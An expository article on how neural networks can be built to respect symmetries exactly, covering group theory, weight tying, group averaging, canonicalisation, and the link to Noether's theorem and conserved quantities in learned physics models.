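# Built-in symmetries of neural networks as guarantees about their behaviour

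## What does it mean for a network to respect a symmetry?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network combines these numbers with the weights by multiplying and adding, passes the results through a fixed curve, and usually repeats this over many layers. The output is another list of numbers, perhaps a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, using many examples, until the outputs are close to the wanted ones. A large network has billions of weights, none of them set by hand, so it is usually very hard to prove anything about what it will do with an input that nobody has tried.

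Engineers can design a network so that a particular change to the input, such as rotating a picture or shuffling a list, provably leaves the output unchanged or alters it in a known way, whatever weights training produces. This property is called a symmetry of the network. The terms for describing it come from group theory, but only a little of that theory is needed here.

### Groups, actions and orbits

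The numbers 3, 4 and 5 add up to 12 in any order. The six possible reorderings of three things form a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. One reordering followed by another is again a reordering, each can be reversed by a reordering, and leaving everything in place counts as one too. Rotations about a point also form a group. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) uses the example of shifting an image by whole pixels. A shift by (n, m) followed by a shift by (p, q) is a shift by (n + p, m + q), and a shift by (−n, −m) undoes the first. Cropping a photograph does not belong to any group, because no transformation can recover the part that was removed.

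The group action is the rule for what each transformation does to a given kind of object. A quarter turn moves the pixels of a picture to new places but leaves the word "cat" unchanged. This matters because a network's input and output are often different kinds of object. For example, *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (Navarro and Wilkinson, 2026) deals with liquid crystals, which are fluids of rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up. Two numbers summarise the alignment and can be drawn as an arrow. If every molecule turns by some angle, the arrow turns by twice that angle. A rod looks the same after half a turn, so half a turn of the molecules has to bring the arrow all the way round to where it started.

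The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Under reordering, the orbit of the list (3, 4, 5) contains six lists, while the orbit of (5, 3, 3) contains three because swapping the two 3s changes nothing.

A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g. It gives one answer for the whole orbit, as addition does. (It may well give the same answer for a different orbit: 2, 4 and 6 also add up to 12, and no reordering turns them into 3, 4 and 5.)

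Often a network's output should change along with its input, rather than stay the same as invariance requires. If a program draws an outline around a shape in a picture and the picture is rotated by 90 degrees, the outline must rotate by 90 degrees too in order to fit the shape. This property is called equivariance and is written f(gx) = g f(x), which means that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. Invariance is the special case in which the transformation does nothing to the output. Computer vision has tasks of both sorts, and *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) analyses image classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel with the thing it belongs to) and object detection in these terms.

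Cohen and Welling argue that the middle layers should be equivariant rather than invariant, even when the final answer should be invariant. If an early layer finds two eyes and a mouth but discards the orientation of each, later layers can't tell a face from a jumble of facial features.

### Built-in and learned symmetries

Two very small networks show the distinction on which everything later depends. Both take three numbers and return one.

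- The first computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and has three weights.
- The second computes w(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) and has one.

The second network is invariant to reordering for any value of w, whereas the first is invariant only if its three weights happen to be equal. If the first network is trained on examples of addition, its weights might settle at 1.000, 0.998 and 1.003. It then returns 12.007 for (3, 4, 5) and 12.001 for (5, 4, 3), which is close enough for most purposes. For (0, 0, 1000) and (1000, 0, 0), however, it returns 1003 and 1000. The numbers in the training examples were too small to show this discrepancy.

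The second network has a built-in symmetry, while the first has, at best, a learned one. *Self-Supervised Learning for Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) defines equivariant networks as those for which the equation holds for any input, any transformation in the group and any value of the parameters. A learned symmetry does not hold for every value of the parameters, and it usually holds only approximately across inputs and transformations. To find out how closely it holds, people have to measure the equivariance error, which is the gap between f(gx) and g f(x), and they can measure it only on the inputs they choose to try.

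Networks often learn symmetries that are not built in. Cohen and Welling cite Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had learned representations equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation without being designed to. More often, engineers encourage a symmetry through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. This method is simple, but Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025) note in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* that it "does not guarantee invariance everywhere". Navarro and Wilkinson point out that a network can learn a symmetry perfectly on its training set and still lack it on new data. Their own seven networks had rotation symmetries built in and satisfied the equation to within single-precision rounding error.

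*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that part of the literature uses "invariant" to mean "not changing very much". Only exact invariance, where the output does not change at all, supports a proof that covers every setting of the weights. Designers achieve exact invariance by forcing weights to be equal, as in the second toy network, or by wrapping an ordinary network in a procedure that removes the effect of the transformation.

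### A short history

The mathematics of symmetry was applied to neural networks early, at first to show what they could not do. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied very simple machines. In one standard form, each hidden unit watches some of the points on a grid and fires if all of them are black, and the machine answers yes if the weighted sum of the firing units reaches a threshold. In their group invariance theorem, they proved that if such a machine's answer is invariant under a finite group of transformations, one can rewrite the machine so that any two hidden units that the group carries into each other have the same weight. The proof averages the machine over all the transformations in the group.

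The blog notes *reading perceptron book* use the theorem to show that a machine can't compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, if each of its units takes only part of the grid as input. Reordering the points never changes how many are black, so the theorem applies to the group of all reorderings, and each unit's weight depends only on how many points it takes as input. The total is then a polynomial in the number of black points, with a degree no higher than the largest number of points that any one unit takes as input. The right answer flips every time one more point turns black, so on a grid of n points the total has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial that does so has degree at least n, so some unit has to take the entire grid as input.

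Minsky and Papert reasoned from a symmetric function to equal weights, whereas later designers imposed equal weights to get the symmetry. The Gradient's *Towards Geometric Deep Learning* traces this approach to the neocognitron, designed by Kunihiko Fukushima at the Japan Broadcasting Corporation. Users of earlier perceptrons had to centre a pattern to get a reliable answer. Fukushima's network could recognise a character that had moved, because it applied the same weights at every position and pooled the results over small neighbourhoods. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories simplified the design and trained it with backpropagation, now the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight. The result was the convolutional network, which they built to read handwritten digits on envelopes for the US Postal Service. AlexNet was a much larger network of the same type.

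A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image. If the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it, apart from effects at the edges. Rotating the image doesn't generally rotate the output, because the filter hasn't rotated. Cohen and Welling made the output follow quarter turns too by applying each filter in all four orientations, and did the same for mirror images. On a dataset of 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, while their version, with about the same number of weights, misclassified 2.28%. A variant that discarded orientation after every layer misclassified 3.21%, which supports their argument for keeping the middle layers equivariant, though only on one small and rather artificial dataset.

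A year later, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) addressed reordering in *Deep Sets*, which designed networks for inputs that have no natural order, such as the points in a laser scan or the galaxies in a cluster. Their main theorem is that, for sets drawn from a countable collection of possible elements, a function ignores order exactly when one can compute it by processing each element separately, adding up the results and processing the sum. In one experiment, they trained networks to add up at most ten digits and then tested them on as many as a hundred. The order-invariant network performed much better on the longer inputs than recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. A later survey, *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), treats Deep Sets as the foundation of the field.

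Safety hardly figures in this history. Researchers built symmetries into networks to make them more accurate or to reduce the data they needed, and the guarantees about behaviour were a by-product. Jegelka and Tahmasebi cite a case from chemistry in which an equivariant model outperformed its rivals with up to a thousand times less training data. Cohen and Welling found that a built-in symmetry improved accuracy even on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which things mostly appear the right way up, so the symmetry was not really present in the data.

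### Order in a transformer

The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then applies attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant every token is to it, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. The mixture is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Attention alone is therefore equivariant to reordering, which means that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, for every setting of the weights.

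This symmetry is a defect for ordinary text, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Designers break it with a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position in the sequence.

They also use an attention mask, a table of which tokens may draw information from which others. In a model that writes from left to right, the mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. This also breaks the reordering symmetry, but it guarantees that changing the tenth token, for example, leaves the network's outputs at the first nine positions exactly the same for every setting of the weights.

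### From geometry to safety

Engineers today build in only a few kinds of symmetry, nearly all of which involve geometry or order. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) gives the standard examples: reordering for graphs (sets of points joined by links), shifts for images, and rotations for three-dimensional objects and molecules.

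Some symmetries prevent failures that a safety engineer would care about. Navarro and Wilkinson mention the microscope images of tissue that pathologists examine for disease. These images have no right way up, so a diagnosis that changed when somebody rotated the image would be unreliable. Building rotation symmetry into the network rules out that failure before training begins.

Other demands on AI systems look similar. A lender's model should give two applicants the same decision if they differ only in ethnicity. A language model's grades for two essays shouldn't depend on which it reads first, and text from an untrusted web page shouldn't alter what an assistant does with a user's password. Each demand has the form of an invariance, since it describes a change to the input that shouldn't affect some part of the output. But there is reason to doubt that a designer could guarantee one of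 them for every input and any weights, as convolutional networks guarantee insensitivity to position. A rotation has an exact formula for where each pixel goes, and nobody has such a formula for turning an applicant into the same person with a different ethnicity.

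## How can an architecture guarantee a symmetry whatever its weights are?

The toy network w(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) gives the same output whatever the order of its inputs because it uses the same weight for all three. Designers of large networks also reuse weights, which they call weight tying, and they can find which weights to tie for a given group with a short calculation.

### Which weights have to be equal

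A linear layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights form a table, or matrix, W, with one row for each output and one column for each input, and the layer turns the list x into the list Wx. Reordering a list is also multiplication by a matrix, P, which contains only zeros and ones. Equivariance therefore requires W(Px) = P(Wx) for every x. Two matrices that give the same result for every list are the same matrix, so the requirement amounts to

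WP = PW

for every P in the group. In the usual phrase, W commutes with the group. The same condition applies to rotations and to anything else that acts through matrices. The input x has dropped out of it, so a designer who checks the weights has checked every input at once.

The smallest interesting group consists of swapping two inputs and leaving them as they are. Let P be the matrix that performs the swap, and suppose W has rows (p, q) and (r, s). Then WP is W with its columns exchanged, so its rows are (q, p) and (s, r). PW is W with its rows exchanged, so its rows are (r, s) and (p, q). These are equal exactly when p = s and q = r, so W must have rows (a, b) and (b, a), where a and b can be any numbers.

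Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, use this form in a walking humanoid robot, with large blocks of weights in place of the single numbers a and b. The symmetry is between the robot's left and right. Mirroring the robot swaps the two sides, but it also reverses the sign of some joint angles. Yu and colleagues therefore sort the sensor readings into a left half and a right half before the first layer, with the necessary signs already reversed in the right half. The waist angle has no partner, so it goes into the left half as it is and into the right half with its sign reversed. Mirroring the readings then just exchanges the two halves.

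For larger groups of reorderings, Jegelka and Tahmasebi give a general rule. Each weight joins one input position to one output position, and two weights must be equal whenever some reordering in the group carries the first pair of positions to the second. If the group contains all reorderings, it can carry any position to any other, so the weights that join a position to itself must all be equal. It can also carry any two different positions to any other two, so the remaining weights must all be equal too. Zaheer and colleagues proved that these layers, and no others, are equivariant to all reorderings:

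W = λI + γ11ᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list as it is, and 11ᵀ is a matrix full of ones, which replaces every entry with the list's sum. The layer multiplies each number by λ and adds γ times the list's sum.

With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the list (1, 0, 3) sums to 4 and becomes (6, 4, 10). Moving the 3 to the front gives (3, 1, 0), which becomes (10, 6, 4), so the 10 has moved to the front as well. With λ = −1 and γ = ½, the two lists become (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 2), so the last output again moves to the front.

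A larger group leaves fewer weights free. A layer that maps 1,000 numbers to 1,000 numbers has a million weights. Equivariance to shifts that wrap around at the end leaves 1,000 of them free, and equivariance to all reorderings leaves two. A layer equivariant to all reorderings can still have many free weights, because each item in the list can itself be a list of features. With 100 features per item, λ and γ become 100-by-100 matrices, which gives 20,000 free weights however many items there are.

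A designer can also tie too many weights together. In a table of film ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, the order of the rows and the order of the columns don't matter, but shuffling all the cells together would destroy the information about who rated what. The rule gives four weights here: one from a cell to itself, one to other cells in its row, one to other cells in its column, and one to all the rest. *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* (2018) proves that tying weights in this way makes a layer equivariant to reorderings of rows and columns but to no others, and that a layer with fewer ties would not be equivariant to them.

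### From one layer to a whole network

A layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each output and passes the result through a fixed curve. The biases need tying too. Cohen and Welling allow one bias for all the transformed copies of a filter, where an ordinary design might give each copy its own. If the network applies the same curve to every entry, reordering the entries before or after applying it gives the same result.

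That argument relies on the group only moving entries around. Suppose instead that the two entries are the coordinates of an arrow that the group rotates, and the curve is the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the curve to the arrow (1, 0) leaves it unchanged, and a half turn then gives (−1, 0). If the half turn comes first, the curve changes (−1, 0) to (0, 0). Designers who work with rotating arrows therefore need other curves, such as one that rescales an arrow according to its length.

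Once every layer is equivariant, so is the stack. If f₁ and f₂ are two layers, then

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x))

and the same step works for a third layer or a hundredth. For an invariant answer, the designer adds a final step that discards the order, such as summing the entries.

### Why training cannot undo it

In a tied layer, the program stores the number a once and uses it in two places. Training computes how changing a would affect the error through both places together, then updates a. No update can make the values in the two places differ, because both come from the same stored number. Every possible setting of the weights therefore has the tied form, including the random initial weights and any setting that training can't reach.

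This holds even if the data contradict the symmetry. Suppose the two training examples for a swap-equivariant layer demand that (1, 0) should give (5, 0) and that (0, 1) should give (0, 1). A layer with four free weights fits both perfectly and isn't equivariant. The tied layer returns (a, b) for the first input and (b, a) for the second, and the setting with the smallest squared error is a = 3, b = 0. It is wrong on both examples and still exactly equivariant. Bad data, a badly chosen objective or a saboteur who can edit only the weights would all leave the symmetry intact. A programmer who adds an untied layer afterwards would remove it, since the guarantee belongs to the program rather than to the numbers. (Computer arithmetic also introduces small rounding errors.)

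### Group convolution

A convolutional layer ties weights for the group of shifts. At position x it computes the sum of f(y)ψ(y − x) over all pixels y, where f is the image and ψ is the filter. In other words, it places the filter at x and measures how well the image matches it. Cohen and Welling generalised this from placing the filter at x to transforming it by g:

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), summed over every h in the group

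The output has one number for each transformation g. For shifts and quarter turns, these numbers form four planes, one for each orientation of the filter. If the upright filter responds to edges that are dark above and light below, such an edge produces a response in the upright filter's plane. Turning the picture by 90 degrees moves that response to the next plane, at the rotated position.

The proof is a change of variable. Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). Substituting h = uk turns the sum into Σ f(k) ψ(g⁻¹uk), where k runs over the whole group because h does. This is the original output at u⁻¹g, so the output is also transformed by u. The proof holds for any values of ψ, which are the weights. In the first layer the sum runs over pixels, because an image has a value for each position but not for each orientation, and the same substitution works.

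Cohen and Welling point out that an ordinary convolutional network would also have this symmetry if it happened to learn all four rotated copies of each filter. But the symmetry would be learned, so further training could change one copy without changing the other three.

### What tied networks can represent

Tying weights rules out functions that lack the symmetry, as intended, but it might also rule out some that have it. Mathematicians call a family of networks universal if its members can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A symmetric family counts as universal if it can do this for every continuous function with the same symmetry.

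For sets, the form in the Deep Sets theorem, ρ(Σφ(x)), covers far more than addition. The function φ is applied to each element, and ρ is applied to the total. For example, this form can compute a variance with φ(x) = (1, x, x²). For the list (3, 4, 5), the totals are 3, 12 and 50, and ρ computes 50/3 − (12/3)² = 2/3. The theorem is a little weaker for elements from a continuum, such as real numbers. *Advances in Set Function Learning* states it for sets of a fixed size, where this form can approximate any continuous order-invariant function as closely as desired. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) credits Segol and Lipman with extending universality to equivariant networks made of the λ-and-γ layers.

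Rotations are harder because the only matrices that commute with every rotation of the plane are those that rotate and rescale. An equivariant linear layer that turns one arrow into another can therefore only rotate and rescale it. For this reason, Jegelka and Tahmasebi warn that stacks of equivariant linear layers may not be universal. One remedy is to feed in products of the coordinates along with the coordinates themselves. Another, which they take from Villar and colleagues (2021), drops weight tying. Any function of a set of points that is unchanged by rotations and reflections about the origin is a function of the inner products of pairs of points, which encode the points' distances from the origin and the angles between them. A designer can calculate these inner products and feed them to an ordinary network, whose output can't change when the points are rotated or reflected because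 its inputs don't change.

Each of these designs fixes the group in advance. Jegelka and Tahmasebi describe a more flexible design, by Goel and colleagues in 2025, in which an extra input selects the group. It starts with a network h that is equivariant to a large group when the data x and a label v transform together, so that h(gx, gv) = g h(x, v). If some g leaves the label unchanged, then h(gx, v) = g h(x, v), so the network is equivariant to that g acting on the data alone. For example, if v marks five items in a list as "red" and five as "blue", the guarantee covers reorderings within each colour but not between them. If every item has a different label, no symmetry remains, which is how a positional encoding removes the reordering symmetry of attention. The same weights can therefore be used with several groups, and each guarantee holds whatever the weights are.

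### Averaging an existing model

Many organisations have a trained model that they would rather not rebuild. Group averaging makes any model f equivariant to a finite group G, with no access to its weights:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx), summed over every g in G

Here |G| is the number of transformations. The procedure transforms the input in every possible way, runs the model on each version, undoes the transformation on each output and takes the mean. To see that the result is equivariant, transform the input by h and write k = gh, so that g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹:

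f̄(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(ghx) = h (1/|G|) Σ k⁻¹ f(kx) = h f̄(x)

The second step is valid because gh runs over the whole group as g does. Nothing in the proof mentions what is inside f.

The earlier toy network with weights 1.000, 0.998 and 1.003 gave 1003 for (0, 0, 1000) and 1000 for (1000, 0, 0). Averaging its output over all six orderings of the input gives about 1000.33 in both cases, so the answers now agree exactly. Both are still slightly wrong, though, and the answer for (1000, 0, 0) was correct before averaging.

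Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, show that this average is also the equivariant model closest to the original, meaning that its outputs have the smallest total squared distance from the original model's outputs over all transformed copies of an input. If the transformations preserve lengths, undoing them reduces the problem to finding the point with the smallest total squared distance from a set of points, which is their mean.

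Averaging also does not reduce expressive power. Suppose f is within ε of an equivariant target everywhere. If the transformations again preserve lengths, each term g⁻¹f(gx) is within ε of the target at x, and their mean is too. Therefore, if the original family of models is universal, the averaged family is universal for equivariant functions.

The group need not be geometric. Basu and colleagues used one with a single swap, which exchanges "left" and "right" in a command and LEFT and RIGHT in the sequence of actions that the model produces. The guarantee is that commands that differ only by this exchange produce actions that differ only by the same exchange, even if one of the commands never appeared in training. (They also used averaging to reduce bias in generated text.)

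Averaging over every transformation takes one model run for each. Quarter turns need four runs, but there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to order 50 items. Averaging over a random sample of the orderings is feasible, but the symmetry is then no longer guaranteed to be exact.

Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, found that plain averaging also performs poorly without further training. They suspect that a pretrained model produces good features for some versions of an input and bad ones for others, so the mean mixes the two. They add a small network that gives each transformed input a weight in the average. The proof still holds, because the weight depends only on the transformed input gx, and every member of an orbit has the same set of transformed copies. In their test with quarter turns on one image model, weighted averaging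 took 23.5 seconds and plain averaging took 14.15.

### Standard forms and sudden jumps

Canonicalisation needs only one run of the model. A fixed procedure first brings the input to a standard form, for example by sorting a list. The lists (5, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 5) both become (3, 4, 5), so any model gives the same output for both. If the output should be equivariant rather than invariant, the procedure then undoes the sorting in the model's output. This doesn't limit expressive power either, because a function that ignores order is fully determined by its values on sorted lists.

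Sorting a model's inputs can make its output discontinuous. Sorting plain numbers is harmless, since (5, 3, 3) and (5, 3.01, 3) become (3, 3, 5) and (3, 3.01, 5), which are still close. But suppose the inputs are points with two coordinates, sorted by the first coordinate, with ties broken by the second. The points (3, 7) and (3, 80) stay in that order, but if the first point moves slightly, to (3.01, 7), it goes to second place. The model then receives 80 where it had received 7, and its output may change completely, although the input barely moved.

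No other sorting rule avoids this. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that continuous canonicalisation doesn't exist for reorderings of two or more points with two or more coordinates, or for rotations once there are at least as many points as dimensions. In the simplest case, two points sit at the ends of a stick, and the rule lists one of them first. As the stick turns slowly about its middle, a continuous rule must keep the same end first, because the points never meet. After half a turn, the points occupy the same two locations as at the start, so the rule must list the same location first as it did then. But the end that started first is now at the other location, so the rule can't be continuous.

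The symmetry remains exact, so two reorderings of the same points always get the same answer. But the architecture no longer guarantees that nearby inputs get nearby answers, and a designer who cares about reliability might well consider that a bad trade.

A compromise is to average over a few transformations, chosen according to the input. For a cloud of points in three dimensions, these can come from its three principal axes, the perpendicular directions that describe how it spreads out. Each axis can point either way, so there are eight combinations to average over, instead of the infinitely many rotations and reflections in a full average. But this doesn't generally remove the jumps, because a tiny change to a nearly round cloud can turn its axes by a large angle. Dym and colleagues prove that, for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, the full average is the only equally weighted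 one that always preserves continuity.

Their solution is to let the weights in the average depend on the input. As the points move, weight can pass gradually from one ordering to another. Their bounds give these figures for 50 points in three dimensions:

| Method for ignoring order | Model runs | Preserves continuity? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over every ordering | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ | yes |
| Sort, then run once | 1 | no |
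| Weighted average, if no two points coincide | 147 are enough | yes |
| Weighted average, if points may coincide | more than 25; 6.25 million are enough | yes |

Lin and Levie propose another method, in which the standard form depends on the model as well as the input. They compare it to a person turning a sheet of paper round to see whether the picture on it looks like a horse from any angle. For each possible class, the method uses the highest score that any rotation gives. All rotated copies of a picture have the same highest score, so the result is invariant. It is also continuous, because a small change to the picture that alters the score at every angle by less than ε also alters the highest score by less than ε. Lin and Levie prove that the method is universal, and in their tests on molecules, proteins and point clouds it outperformed fixed canonicalisation, data augmentation and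 equivariant architectures. The exact guarantee requires finding the true maximum. A search that tries only some angles may miss it, and may miss it by different amounts for two rotated copies of the same picture.

### Training for symmetry instead

Data augmentation and penalty terms encourage the same behaviour through training. A penalty adds the squared equivariance error, multiplied by a strength μ, to the training loss. Both methods leave every setting of the weights possible.

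For the two contradictory examples from earlier, the best fit with four free weights had 5 and 1 on the diagonal, a gap of 4. Adding a penalty of strength μ reduces the gap to 4/(1 + 2μ), which is about 0.19 for μ = 10 and 0.002 for μ = 1,000, but no finite μ makes it zero. Augmentation does better here because the swapped copies bring both diagonal weights to 3 if training runs to convergence. But a large network, unlike this four-weight layer, can respect the symmetry on the training inputs and break it elsewhere.

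Engineers sometimes prefer the weaker method of training on mirrored data. In Yu and colleagues' robot, the part that processes camera images and joint readings has a built-in mirror symmetry, while the part that controls movement has none and is instead trained with mirrored copies of its experience added to the data. They wanted the controller to be able to explore asymmetric movements, since a strictly symmetric one may have trouble breaking the symmetry when the robot stands in a neutral pose. The built-in symmetry of the first part also reduces computation, because mirroring its compact output is equivalent to mirroring the images and processing them again. When they tried ordinary augmentation of the raw images for comparison, training needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on their usual graphics card.

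## Is a built-in symmetry like a conservation law in physics?

Two skaters who push each other apart on frictionless ice have the same total momentum before and after. (Momentum is mass times velocity, so movements in opposite directions partly cancel.) Proving this doesn't require knowing how hard they push, only that the push depends on where the skaters are relative to each other and not on where they are on the ice. Similarly, a network with tied weights keeps its symmetry whatever values the weights take. Some such networks also keep a quantity constant, but most don't, because the proof in physics needs more than a symmetry.

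### Noether's theorem

In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that every continuous symmetry of a system has a corresponding conserved quantity, provided that the system's motion follows from a Hamiltonian or an action. *Noether* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) lists the best-known cases. Energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times, momentum if they are the same in all places, and angular momentum if they are the same in all directions.

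A Hamiltonian H is a function of the positions q and momenta p of all the particles, and it usually equals the total energy. It determines the motion through two equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

If two particles are on a line and H doesn't change when both move by the same distance s, then the derivative of H with respect to s is zero, so ∂H/∂q₁ + ∂H/∂q₂ = 0. By the second equation of motion, dp₁/dt + dp₂/dt = 0, so the total momentum p₁ + p₂ never changes. The argument works for any H with this symmetry, just as the proofs for tied layers work for any weights.

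The other version starts from a Lagrangian L, which in simple cases is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The action is the total of L over time, and the system follows a path for which small changes leave the action unchanged to first order. If a symmetry moves the position q in the direction dq/ds, the conserved quantity is (∂L/∂q̇)·(dq/ds), where q̇ is the velocity. For an ordinary particle with a symmetry under shifts in position, this quantity is mass times velocity.

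Noether's theorem requires a continuous symmetry, because its proof takes a derivative with respect to the size of the transformation. For example, suppose a particle in a plane has potential energy x⁴ + y⁴, which is unchanged by a quarter turn but not by a 10-degree turn. At the point (1, 2) the force is (−4, −32) and the torque, xF_y − yF_x, is −24, so the particle's angular momentum is changing. A quarter-turn symmetry therefore doesn't guarantee that angular momentum is conserved. The theorem gives no conserved quantity for a symmetry under reorderings either, because a swap of two items can't be made slightly smaller.

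### Networks that learn a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian

The theorem applies directly to a network that represents the Hamiltonian of a physical system. In *Generalizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Equivariance to Lie Groups*, Finzi, Stanton and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on simulations of six particles moving in a plane and connected by springs. The network takes the particles' positions and the properties of the particles and springs, and returns an energy. A program differentiates this energy to get the equations of motion, then solves them step by step. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted positions and momenta match the data.

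Finzi and colleagues could choose what the simulated particles conserved by changing the network's symmetry. Networks with a built-in shift symmetry conserved linear momentum, and those with a rotation symmetry conserved angular momentum, apart from a small error from the numerical solver. They also point out that the converse of Noether's theorem holds, so a learned Hamiltonian conserves momentum only if it has the corresponding symmetry. Momentum will therefore drift if a network has learned the symmetry only approximately.

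Müller (2023), in *Exact conservation laws for neural network integrators of dynamical systems*, did the same with Lagrangians. For a planet orbiting a star with position q and velocity q̇, the first layer of his network passes on only the inner products q·q, q̇·q̇ and q·q̇. This makes the Lagrangian invariant under rotation, so Noether's theorem guarantees a conserved angular momentum for every setting of the weights.

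However, the guarantee applies to the angular momentum defined by the learned Lagrangian, which may differ from the planet's true angular momentum. Suppose the learned Lagrangian gives a planet of mass 1 an effective mass of 1.001 near the star and 0.999 far away. The learned angular momentum stays constant, so in the predicted orbit the true angular momentum must rise by 0.2% as the planet moves outwards. Even an untrained network would conserve its own version of angular momentum exactly, while predicting orbits that bear no relation to real ones.

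In practice, the built-in symmetry made a large difference to the true quantities as well. Müller compared networks with and without the symmetry layer on three simulated systems, with a little random noise in the training data:

| System | Drift without built-in symmetry | Drift with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planet orbiting a star | about 100% within two orbits, then unbounded | under 0.1% |
| Particle orbiting under general relativity | about 10% | under 0.1% |
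| Two interacting particles in four dimensions | 10% to 100% | at most 1% |

The figures are for true angular momentum and, in the last row, for linear momentum too. Even the best network in the last row put the particles well away from their true final positions, because its predicted particles followed roughly the right paths but lagged behind. Conserving the right quantity rules out some errors, such as an orbit tipping out of its plane, but still allows others, such as particles arriving late.

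### Networks that predict forces directly

A network can also output the force on each particle directly, without a Hamiltonian. This is simpler and avoids differentiating an energy. Such a network can still be exactly equivariant, but the proof of Noether's theorem no longer applies.

Suppose two particles sit at q₁ and q₂ on a line, and the network predicts a force of −(q₁ − q₂) on the first and 0.9(q₁ − q₂) on the second. Shifting both particles by the same distance leaves the forces unchanged, so the network has exact translation symmetry. But the forces don't cancel, so momentum isn't conserved. When the particles are one unit apart, their total momentum changes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and the pair accelerates with no outside force acting on it.

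Finzi and colleagues tested this by comparing three networks on the spring problem. One predicted the motion directly with a built-in shift symmetry, one learned a Hamiltonian without the symmetry, and one learned a Hamiltonian with it. Only the last conserved linear momentum. Müller makes the same point about an earlier network that simulated thousands of particles by predicting forces. Its designers encoded relative positions to capture the shift symmetry, which improved its predictions, but the network did not conserve momentum exactly.

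Energy can fare even worse. If the forces come from a learned Hamiltonian that doesn't depend on time, the learned energy is constant, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

If a network predicts forces directly, they may not be the derivative of any energy. Physicists call such forces non-conservative, and a particle can gain energy from them by moving around a closed loop.

For example, suppose a particle moves in a plane and the true force pulls it towards the centre in proportion to its distance. A network predicts this pull correctly but adds a sideways push, at right angles to the pull and 1% as strong. Rotating the particle's position rotates both parts by the same angle, so the predicted force is exactly rotation-equivariant. If the particle circles in the direction of the push, the push increases its energy by about 6.5% per lap. The energy doubles after 11 laps and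 is more than 500 times its original value after 100, though a force error of 1% might look excellent on a test set. Angular momentum also grows, despite the exact rotational symmetry.

Short tests of a simulation can miss this problem. Errors that vary randomly from one moment to the next may largely cancel, but the sideways push always acts in the same sense, so its effect can build up over a longer run. Adding more symmetry wouldn't solve the problem in general. A mirror symmetry would exclude this particular push but not every non-conservative force, whereas deriving the forces from a single energy excludes all of them.

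### The path of training

Training also changes a state, the weights, over time, and some symmetries of the weights, rather than of the input, produce conserved quantities here too. For example, the network f(x) = uvx multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Doubling u and halving v gives the same function, so the error can't change either.

With the single training example x = 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Write r for the error, uv − 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights downhill in small steps, and in the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, they obey

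du/dt = −rv and dv/dt = −ru

The rate of change of u² − v² is −2ruv + 2ruv = 0, so u² − v² is constant. If training starts at u = 2 and v = 0, it must end where uv = 1 and u² − v² = 4, at about u = 2.06 and v = 0.49. If it starts with two equal positive weights, it ends at u = v = 1.

This resembles Noether's theorem, but Głuch and Urbanke note that gradient flow has no Lagrangian of its own and arises from one only in the limit where friction dominates and the moving object's mass goes to zero. The proof is also simpler. The loss doesn't change in the direction of the symmetry, so its gradient, which gradient flow follows, must be perpendicular to that direction. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, derive many of the known conservation laws of training from this fact.

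The results also differ from those in physics. In mechanics, symmetry under rotation gives a conserved angular momentum. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, found that their general method gives no conserved quantity for rotations of the weights. It gives only the rule that, at every moment, the turning of one layer's weights and that of the next must cancel. This rule constrains the velocities of the weights, but in general it doesn't yield a number that can be computed from the weights at the start of training and checked at the end.

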